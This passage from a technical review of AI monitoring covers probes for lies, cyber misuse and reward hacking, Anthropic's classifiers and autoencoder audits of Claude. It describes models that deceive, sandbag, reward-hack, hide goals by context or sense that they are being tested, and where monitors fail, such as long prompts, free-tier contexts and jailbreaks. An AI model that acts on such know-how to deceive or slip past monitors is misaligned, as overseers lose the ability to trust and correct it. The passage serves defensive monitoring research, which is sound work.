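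The eighth model does badly on maths questions in English but performs normally in other languages. The probe's AUROC for its denials was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this habit, in which case denying it isn't a lie. Their best evidence is that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This explanation is plausible, so the low score may not be a failure to detect lies, but the probe still would not help a company that needs to know whether a model is underperforming on purpose.

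Seven of the eight models came from *Did you lie?*, whose own probe reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.65. The two results are hard to compare because the measures differ and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that were visible in the model's written reasoning. The probe may also add less than its score suggests, because comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying the lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

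One of the models also shows that a lie detector's performance can depend on context. The researchers trained this model to steer business customers towards a particular supplier, but to behave normally with users on the free tier. The detector's AUROC was 0.997 when the model denied this goal to business customers, but 0.75 when it made the same denial on the free tier. There, a threshold with a 2% false positive rate caught only 2% of the denials, so an auditor who tested only the free tier would probably have found nothing.

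### A direction without labelled lies

Al Zami and colleagues tried to cover many kinds of deception without labelled lies. They had models play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as a direction. Their main version used 12 deceptive characters, including some who know an answer but deny it, and 13 honest ones.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the role-play direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across six data sets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes trained on one data set and tested on the others. It also beat the ordinary probes in Mistral and Gemma, but in Qwen it scored 0.453 to their 0.559. Getting Qwen to stay in character more often barely helped.

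The role-play direction's advantage in Llama depended partly on how narrow the competing probes were. Without the data set on hazardous knowledge, a probe trained on all the other data sets together scored 0.915, and the role-play direction scored 0.917. A direction based on flattering and non-flattering roles scored 0.936 even though none of those roles was designed to be deceptive, so good transfer doesn't show that a direction measures deception.

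To remove the effect of wording, the researchers took only Llama's replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The role-play directions had AUROCs between 0.712 and 0.721, but random directions scored as high as 0.733 on this small sample. The test therefore gave no good evidence that the role-play directions can distinguish lies from honest admissions of ignorance when the wording is the same.

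The researchers built a second direction for this narrower problem. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They followed every question with the same denial of knowledge, written as the model's reply, so the direction couldn't depend on the reply's wording. The table shows how well it separated lies from honest denials, alongside the top of the range for random directions.

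| Model | Knowledge direction | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The results in Llama and Mistral are encouraging, but the lies and honest denials answered different questions, which may explain some of the difference. The result in Gemma rests on only 34 lies. Adding the two directions did not significantly change the average in Llama. At strict thresholds, each of the six detectors the researchers checked caught fewer than half of the lies in all four models.

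### One broad probe or several narrow ones

Checkervarty's data suggest that neither data requirements nor accuracy is a strong reason to split "follows the instruction" or "high-stakes" into separate probes when a designer knows all the kinds each concept covers and has real examples of each. One "follows the instruction" probe needed 75 mixed examples to get half of its gain, while six separate probes at 17 each would need 102 in total. For "high-stakes", one probe needed 16 examples, and four separate ones would need 48 in total. With enough data, the mixed probes' median AUROC was at most 0.02 lower than that of the specialised probes.

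Several narrow probes can also raise more false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of harmless replies and their errors are independent, together they flag about 15%. To keep the total near 1%, each could flag only about 0.06%. The total would be lower for probes that give similar scores, such as those for evasion and white lies, but similar probes also catch many of the same cases, so they add less coverage.

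Narrow probes are more useful when a company wants to detect one kind of behaviour and ignore similar ones. A probe for overt lies can avoid flagging the villain in a story, and a reviewer learns more from the label "denied knowing the answer" than from "deception". Natarajan and colleagues recommend defining the specific threat first and testing each probe on matching cases. This requires knowing the threat in advance, and their results show that even naming it correctly doesn't guarantee the best probe.

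A broad probe is more likely to work on a kind of case that nobody listed, but how much more likely depends on the concept. When Checkervarty removed one real kind from the training data, training on the remaining kinds gave 95% of the improvement on the removed kind for "high-stakes", but only 51% for "follows the instruction". Nobody has a comparable figure for all forms of deception.

The deception studies suggest keeping the definition narrow and the examples varied. Hollinsworth and colleagues used many situations but one definition, and their probes transferred to new tasks and to lies of a different type. Moustafa and colleagues mixed fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and the mixture never gave the best results. The two studies also differed greatly in the amount of data and the type of probe, so the definition may not fully explain their different results.

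A practical way to start is to train one probe for knowingly false statements and tag every training and test example by kind of falsehood. The designer can then report the AUROC for each kind and add a narrow probe where the broad one fails. Omission and deliberate underperformance each need their own test from the start, because a definition based on false statements excludes omission, and underperformance may involve no statement at all.

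## From a probe's score to an alarm in use

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The paper's probes take activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they cover what users send to the model but not its replies.

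### Where defence ends and attack begins

Fixing a weakness in a server often requires knowing how an attacker would exploit it, so defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. Anthropic wants defenders to be able to scan their own code with its model Claude Fable 5, and it describes this difficulty with the model's safeguards. Attack requests also look somewhat like ordinary programming requests, which are far more common.

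The Gemini team used three kinds of example to set the boundary. Security experts collected and labelled attack requests, such as one asking how to carry out an SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database. They also labelled "hard negatives", harmless requests that look like attacks. These included questions about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, requests to review code for weaknesses, and questions from people learning on security training sites. The third kind was ordinary traffic, mostly coding and chat, with personal information removed.

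Some of these labels are hard to get right because a student on a training site could ask the SQL injection question word for word. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of their probes' mistakes.

They also built conversations that start harmlessly and become malicious over several turns, and similar ones that stay harmless. They deliberately made the test data different from the training data. For example, the ordinary traffic used for training came from one Google product, and that used for testing came from another.

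### Short training examples, very long prompts

The attack requests used for training were under 10,000 tokens long, but a user can paste in an entire codebase. To test longer prompts, the researchers placed attack requests before, after or between large collections of code. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way, with an average length of over 900,000 tokens.

A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt fails on these inputs. Suppose a probe scores each harmless token −2 and each token of a ten-token dangerous passage +4, and the alarm sounds above 0. The last row below has no dangerous passage, but one harmless token happens to score +5.

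| Prompt | Average of all tokens | Highest single token | Highest average of ten neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, 10 of them dangerous | +1.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| 1,000 tokens, 10 of them dangerous | −1.94 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one stray high score | −1.99 | +5.0 | −1.3 |

Averaging works on the short prompt but misses the same passage in the long one. Taking the maximum finds it in both but also raises a false alarm over the stray token. Such false alarms are more likely in longer prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a stray high score, a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine. Averaging over short windows before taking the maximum avoids both mistakes here.

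The results for Gemini follow the same pattern. The attention probes in the table learn how much weight to give each token.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average, then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention, whole prompt | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% |
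| Attention, whole prompt, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The second probe follows an earlier design from Anthropic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had also found that a short dangerous passage gets lost in a long average. They update a running score $m_t$ at each token, using that token's score $s_t$, and keep the highest value it reaches:

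$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$$

The newest token always gets half the weight, so one stray score can still raise an alarm. In the example, the running score would jump from −2 to +1.5. This may be why the design flagged so many harmless prompts in the Gemini tests, including 75% of the harmless conversations about security.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The researchers chose the ten-token windows for later experiments.

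### Deciding which mistakes matter most

A probe's designers still have to choose the threshold $\tau$ above which it raises an alarm. Kramár and colleagues gave each type of error a weight $w_i$ and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average on separate validation data:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \text{error}_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight was 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for flagging a hard negative. These weights reflect a judgement that people doing security work can tolerate an occasional false alarm, while everyone else should almost never see one.

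The researchers at first gave missed attacks a weight of only 1, but raised it because the probes were missing too many. The table shows the results for the ten-token design under both settings. For each setting, they trained 100 versions and kept the one that did best on the validation data.

| Test | Missed attack weighted 1 | Missed attack weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
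| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The second setting flagged over three times as many harmless security questions, even though the written definition of "cyber misuse" and the labels stayed the same. A lower threshold has much the same effect on the person asking such a question as a broader definition.

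Anthropic uses this effect deliberately in its safety classifiers, whether or not they are probes. In a post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic explains that it sets the classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In biology, it at first blocked almost every query and sent the blocked requests to a less capable model. A company can accept more false alarms when the user still gets an answer from another model than when an alarm closes the account. The later Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, according to Anthropic, but its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

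### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one case in 10,000 is bad, and a probe catches 60% of bad cases while flagging 2% of harmless ones. A million cases then produce the following alarms:

| | Cases | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 60 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 19,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,058 |

Only 60 of the 20,058 alarms are right, or 0.3%. If a person spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 1,670 hours, and 40 bad cases would still get through. In general, with a base rate $p$ (the share of cases that are bad), a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are right is

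$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

For half of the alarms in this example to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.006%. Even measuring a rate that low is difficult, because a test on 10,000 harmless cases would produce less than one false alarm on average. The designers would need a much larger sample to know whether they had reached that rate.

Large companies also have far more than a million cases to check. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% could wrongly flag about 481,000 of them.

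### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC doesn't show whether a probe works at such low false positive rates. It measures how well a probe ranks pairs, but it is also the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, from 0 to 100%. False positive rates below 2% make up only a fiftieth of that range. A probe that caught nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would have an AUROC of 0.98 but be useless to a company that can't accept a 2% false positive rate.

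Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found a gap of this kind. They gave AI agents everyday tasks like returning a purchase, then added pressure, such as a corrupted file or an order that conflicted with the user's request. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what it had done. They trained one probe to detect claims that the record contradicted, and combined it with two others to also target concealment and evasive wording.

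| Target | AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three kinds of deception | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Of the 37 tasks with false claims in the test, the first probe caught seven at 1%, 21 at 2% and all of them at 5%. With so few tasks, these detection rates are rough, but they show how much a small change in the threshold can matter.

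The false positive rates also understate how often a harmless task would set off an alarm. Zhang and colleagues counted detections per task but false positives per turn, and the benchmark's tasks averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of harmless 16-turn tasks. The true share is probably lower, because a probe that wrongly flags one turn may well flag the next for the same reason. A company that wants to know how many tasks its staff will have to review should measure false positives per task.

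Another limitation is that the agents in this test were Gemini models, while the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. The results therefore show that a second model's activations can help identify false reports, but they don't show that the agent's own activations reveal them.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates. It covers rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. If the measure is scaled so that a perfect probe scores 1, the probe that catches nothing below a 2% false positive rate scores only 0.35, while a probe that catches 95% of bad cases at every rate in the range scores 0.95. On ordinary AUROC, the first probe could still score higher, with 0.98 against 0.95.

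### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A language model that reads the whole request usually makes fewer mistakes than a probe, but running one on every request is expensive. A cascade uses the probe to decide which requests the language model should check. In the Gemini design, the probe's score $s$ is compared with two thresholds:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{no alarm} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model decides} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{alarm} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

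The invented "cyber attack" probe at the start of the report scored ten replies. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, the ransomware and the server exploit raise an alarm at once, and the three lowest-scoring replies pass. The language model checks the other five, including the lecture notes and the "backup" script. If it judges them correctly, the cascade catches every attack without a false alarm, which no single threshold on the probe could do.

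The ten-token probe scored 2.64% on the test data by Kramár and colleagues' weighted error measure, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. Running the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. Using the probe and sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using either one alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that outperformed Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost.

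These two figures may not describe the same settings. If deferred requests cost as much as average ones, sending 8% of all requests to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, while a fiftieth of the cost would correspond to about 2%. An appendix to the paper gives about 3% for the setting where the main text gives 8%. The saving is large in every case, but a company planning its budget would have to measure its own deferral rate.

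The margins of error are also wide, and most of the cascades' confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking of the best designs is uncertain. The researchers tested one kind of misuse and did not study whether a probe could stop a reply partway through. They warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. Every method they tried, including the language models, missed some attacks using publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

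A cascade can make the alarms in the base-rate example more useful. Suppose a language model checks all 20,058 cases that the probe flagged, which are 2% of the traffic, and confirms 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. Then 54 real and about 200 false alarms remain, so 21% of the alarms are real. This estimate may be optimistic, because harmless requests that the probe misclassifies as attacks may be hard for the language model to classify too.

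The second stage can't recover the 40 bad cases that the probe missed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit this, since the stronger model never checks a request that the weaker one scores as harmless. Lowering the first threshold reduces the risk but sends more traffic to the language model.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic first protected its models with separate classifiers that checked the user's input and the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On 5,000 real conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also required 23.7% more computation, according to Anthropic.

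The company's newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), runs a probe first. The system was built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the Gemini probes, its probe uses activations from every layer and keeps scoring while the model writes its reply.

Scoring a reply as it appears makes training harder, because each label describes a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to ask about a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening. The researchers instead weight the loss at each position $t$ by the probe's own score there, before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

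$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the average score over the latest 16 tokens. If the opening scores −2 and a later passage +3, the later passage gets over 99% of the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless without being penalised, but it is heavily penalised for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation. The weighting and the averaging each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

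In the finished system, a probe score above the threshold sends the conversation to a classifier based on a small language model. There is no upper threshold at which the probe decides alone. The final score combines both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, which is another reason not to use it alone.

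In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The system marked 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated cases. False alarms at this final step therefore can't exceed 0.05% of traffic, but we can't tell from this figure how many there were.

Anthropic also paid people to attack each version of the system. The table counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

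| System | Relative computing cost | Serious successful attacks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

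The last system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the second, which is good evidence that a probe can do most of a language-model monitor's work. There is weaker evidence that it is also more robust, because one, two and five successful attacks are too few to rank the last three systems with confidence. Still, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-based version, which is a harder test than the fixed collections of attacks used for many probes.

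In a February article on Claude's ability to find security flaws, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was also deploying probes on the model's internal activity to flag potential misuse. Cyber misuse may be harder to monitor this way than weapons of mass destruction, because many more people have legitimate reasons to ask about cybersecurity.

### When the behaviour is common

Goodfire's probes for reward hacking, announced in September 2026, target a behavior with a much higher base rate. The company found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three open models on three common tests for agents. If 500,000 out of a million runs involve reward hacking, a probe with the same 60% detection rate and 2% false positive rate as before produces 300,000 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. About 97% of its alarms are correct, compared with 0.3% in the earlier example.

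This result depends on how the concept is defined. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include copying a remembered solution, reasoning about hidden tests and recognising an evaluation. If a company wanted alarms only for deliberate tampering with a grader, it would be looking for something rarer, and a larger share of the same probe's alarms would be false.

Goodfire found its signal by taking the difference in means between simple artificial code examples. The internet texts that activated it most strongly included one about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests and one about a program that cheated by hiding information in images. Neither text is much like the code examples, which supports the company's claim that the signal represents something like cheating rather than a feature of the code.

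Goodfire also reports that its probes catch cases that monitors reading the chain of thought miss, but that comparison depends on the threshold chosen for each monitor. Goodfire sells monitoring, so a test by an independent team would be more convincing. If the claim holds, developers could use the probes to pause a training run or find faulty tasks that encourage cheating. Occasional false alarms would matter less during training than in a product where they block users.

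### When the same request gets a different verdict

A probe's output can also depend on how the company runs the model. Servers process requests in batches, and changing the batch size or the precision of the arithmetic slightly alters the activations. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested the effect on probes for sentiment and spam in three language models.

When the probes read the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. When they read generated text, the small differences sometimes led the model to choose a different word, and the two replies then diverged. When the replies diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with no more than 0.15% when the sampled tokens matched. The changes were concentrated near the threshold and went in both directions, so they almost cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

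The probes themselves were therefore stable, at least on these simple tasks. But someone investigating an alarm should run the probe on the saved text instead of asking the model to answer again, because the new reply may not contain whatever set off the alarm.

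## Concepts discovered in the model instead of chosen

Designers of the probes described so far named a concept first and then trained a classifier to detect it. Other methods break activations into parts or turn them into text, and people work out afterwards which concepts are there. This could reveal a danger that nobody had listed in advance, but only if someone interprets the output correctly.

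### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a list of features $z$, and a decoder, which turns the features back into an approximate activation $\hat{h}$. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, give this common version:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

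Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. The loss is the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Another version has no fixed $k$ and instead adds a penalty on the total size of the features:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

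The list of features can be much longer than the activation, but only a few are active at a time. The idea is that all the text on the internet covers an enormous number of concepts, while a single sentence contains very few.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is high when a text is about an attack, and the second is high when it is about encryption. The autoencoder has three features, each with its own direction, and keeps only the largest.

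| Text | Activation | Feature A (1, 0) | Feature B (0, 1) | Feature C (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login page for a bank | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guide to encrypting your own backups | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ransomware | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |

For the ransomware, the encoder computes 2 for A, 2 for B and 2.8 for C, so it keeps C. The decoder multiplies 2.8 by C's direction and gets (2, 2) back. The version with the penalty would also favour C here, because A and B add up to 4, compared with 2.8 for C.

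### Naming a feature, and what the name leaves out

This training does not name the features. To name one, researchers usually show a language model some texts on which the feature has a high value and some on which it has a low value, and ask what the texts with high values have in common. They can check the name by having a model label new texts for that concept and comparing the labels with the feature's values.

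The choice of texts affects the result. If the model sees only the highest-scoring texts, its description may be too narrow to cover those with moderate scores. A vague description may still pass the check if the low-scoring texts are random, because almost any description separates them from the high-scoring ones.

In the example, feature A would be high on fake login pages, password-guessing scripts and similar texts, so a language model might well name it "cyber attack". But its value for ransomware is zero, because feature C activates on ransomware instead. Researchers call this feature absorption. An alarm on the "cyber attack" feature would miss all ransomware, although a probe with weights (1, 0) would give the ransomware and the login page the same score of 2. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in real data, where some headlines contain a concept but don't activate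 its feature.

The autoencoder also loses some information. With the same three features, an activation of (2, 1.6) comes back as (1.8, 1.8), so nobody could tell from the features that the first number was larger.

### Features compared with ordinary probes

These flaws matter less if the features still detect important concepts well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on activations from Gemma-2-9B and another on the features of a sparse autoencoder for the same model. They also repeated the comparison with few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels.

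On average, the features did worse than ordinary logistic regression in all of these conditions. They did better on some individual data sets, but adding them to a combination of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they had wanted the autoencoders to win, but promising results kept disappearing when they looked for stronger methods to compare with.

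Peng and colleagues describe a second large test, in which Wu and colleagues generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four other methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the autoencoder at making a model's output contain a given concept.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to monitoring, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreak prompts. They expected a probe limited to a few features to work better on unfamiliar data because it would be less likely to pick up accidental differences between the examples.

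The researchers trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The training set included four jailbreaks, and the test set had two different ones. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The test set used other harmless tasks, such as repeating the request in capital letters. The researchers read the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

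An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A probe using only the single best feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between the best single feature and the ordinary probe.

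The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt. This probe did significantly worse on the new data than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. This loss explains only part of the result. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case an ordinary probe succeeds by combining many related ones. Or the model may have such a concept that the autoencoder failed to learn.

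The one partial exception in the literature comes from an Anthropic team studying biological misuse. Smith and colleagues report that the team found a slight advantage for features when it took each feature's highest value across the whole prompt, but they suspect that a probe that learns how much weight to give each token would do just as well.

After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. It kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said that ordinary probes could already monitor advanced models using little compute.

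### What the negative results show

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the team's interpretation. He argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That might be false, so even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give better probes.

Marks would prefer a test in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier of biographies that relied on gender. They removed the gender features, although they had no labelled examples that separated gender from the correct answer. Simply deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than it had seemed, but he thinks the argument still holds for harder cases.

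The company whose "cyber attack" examples all came from its own testers has this problem. If one feature responded to attacks and another to the testers' writing style, someone could discard the second without collecting new examples. A reader who replied to Marks doubted that such cases are common, because a team that put as much effort into data as into interpretability could usually create the missing examples. That objection seems right for cyber attacks, since the company could ask other people to write examples. It is less convincing for a concept like "tells users what they want to hear instead of what it believes", because people may not know how to label the examples.

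A member of the DeepMind team replied that the harmful-intent experiment was only one of several reasons for the change in priorities. Attempts to use features to remove knowledge from a model had also failed, and researchers had found many missing or insensitive features. The team member added that people care about the concept of harmful intent, so it counts against autoencoders if ordinary probes can detect it and autoencoder features can't.

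The two positions are compatible. The experiment is good evidence against using features as ready-made detectors of harmful intent, which is the result a monitoring team needs. It is weaker evidence about whether features help people understand a model, because nobody in the experiment used them for that.

### Are features better for finding unknown concepts?

Peng and colleagues think the results depended on whether researchers chose the concept in advance. In the failed tests, researchers started with a concept and used the autoencoder to detect it or act on it. In the successful ones, they used the autoencoder to find concepts that might answer a question, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. The autoencoder supplies a long list of candidates, and ordinary statistics then show which ones predict clicks.

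Unreliable features do less harm in this setting. If a feature called "protests" misses some headlines about protests, the researchers can still relabel the headlines for that topic and check whether it predicts clicks. An alarm that relied on the same feature would miss those cases.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from the same group. In an earlier study of headlines and political speeches, several of these researchers found that an autoencoder produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and that people rated those hypotheses as more helpful. In another study, of how a Claude model writes rhyming couplets, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and changing the features confirmed it.

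In a version for ICML 2026, Peng and colleagues dropped "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the title. They now say that autoencoders are useful for discovery "even if" they are less effective on known concepts. This claim is safer, but later evidence makes the part about discovery less certain too.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether an autoencoder finds anything that a search through ordinary text would not. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the words around it. They then gave a language model one activation to explain, without the text it came from. The language model works in a loop:

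1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to the one it has to explain, and reads their texts.
2. It looks for a common theme, such as music.
3. It averages the activations that fit the theme, which gives a direction for that concept.
4. It removes this direction from the activation and searches again with what is left.

The last step removes the concept, just as researchers do to test whether a model needs it. If texts about music no longer appear in the next search, the language model accepts "music" and looks for another theme. In one example, it then found artists, charts and production credits.

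The researchers tested this on 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress and 200 Wikipedia passages, asking each method for five main concepts per passage. On both collections, the search covered more of the important concepts than a publicly available autoencoder did. The researchers put its coverage at 1.9 times the autoencoder's. The autoencoder's descriptions were also often vaguer.

This seriously challenges the claim that autoencoders are especially good at discovery, but the comparison has limits. Another language model judged the answers, and the test used a general-purpose autoencoder, whereas Peng's group had trained theirs on the data set under study. The search also did badly on the bills at first because the stored documents contained too little legal text, and the researchers had to add some. They noticed the gap because they knew what the bills were about, so someone searching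 for an unknown danger might miss such a gap.

An autoencoder can also miss concepts that are rare in its training data. Researchers at Anthropic found this with a model they had trained to exploit known flaws in its grading system. An auditing agent could find the model's motive with an autoencoder trained on documents that described those flaws, but not with one trained without those documents. This is a serious limitation for monitoring, because the most important unknown concepts may well be rare.

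### Turning an activation into prose

A natural language autoencoder also compresses activations and rebuilds them, but it uses a written description where a sparse autoencoder uses features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from copies of the model they want to study:

1. They run the original model on a text and take an activation from one layer, usually past the middle.
2. They give this activation to a copy of the model, the verbalizer, in place of a word in its prompt. The prompt asks for a description of the activation, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
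3. They give only the description to another copy, the reconstructor, which returns an activation.
4. They compare this activation with the original. The closer the match, the greater the verbalizer's reward.

Training repeats these steps and adjusts both copies, while the original model stays the same. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

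Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 1 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward depends only on the match, so the two copies could learn a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on readable summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised it for moving too far from its starting point. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

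The descriptions also have some connection to what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and converted both versions into activations. They then pushed the model's own activation along the difference between the two. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse" or "house", although the change succeeded only about half the time.

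### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model treated the user as a native speaker of that language, long before it wrote a foreign word and sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Nobody had suspected that the model was making this assumption about users, so a probe for it would have been hard to build.

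In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that, and a separate analysis with sparse features confirmed that it had computed the answer in advance. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the point where the model wrote the number, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

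The most important use was to look for signs that the model knew it was being tested. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each reply, generated a description for each, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. If any description did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested.

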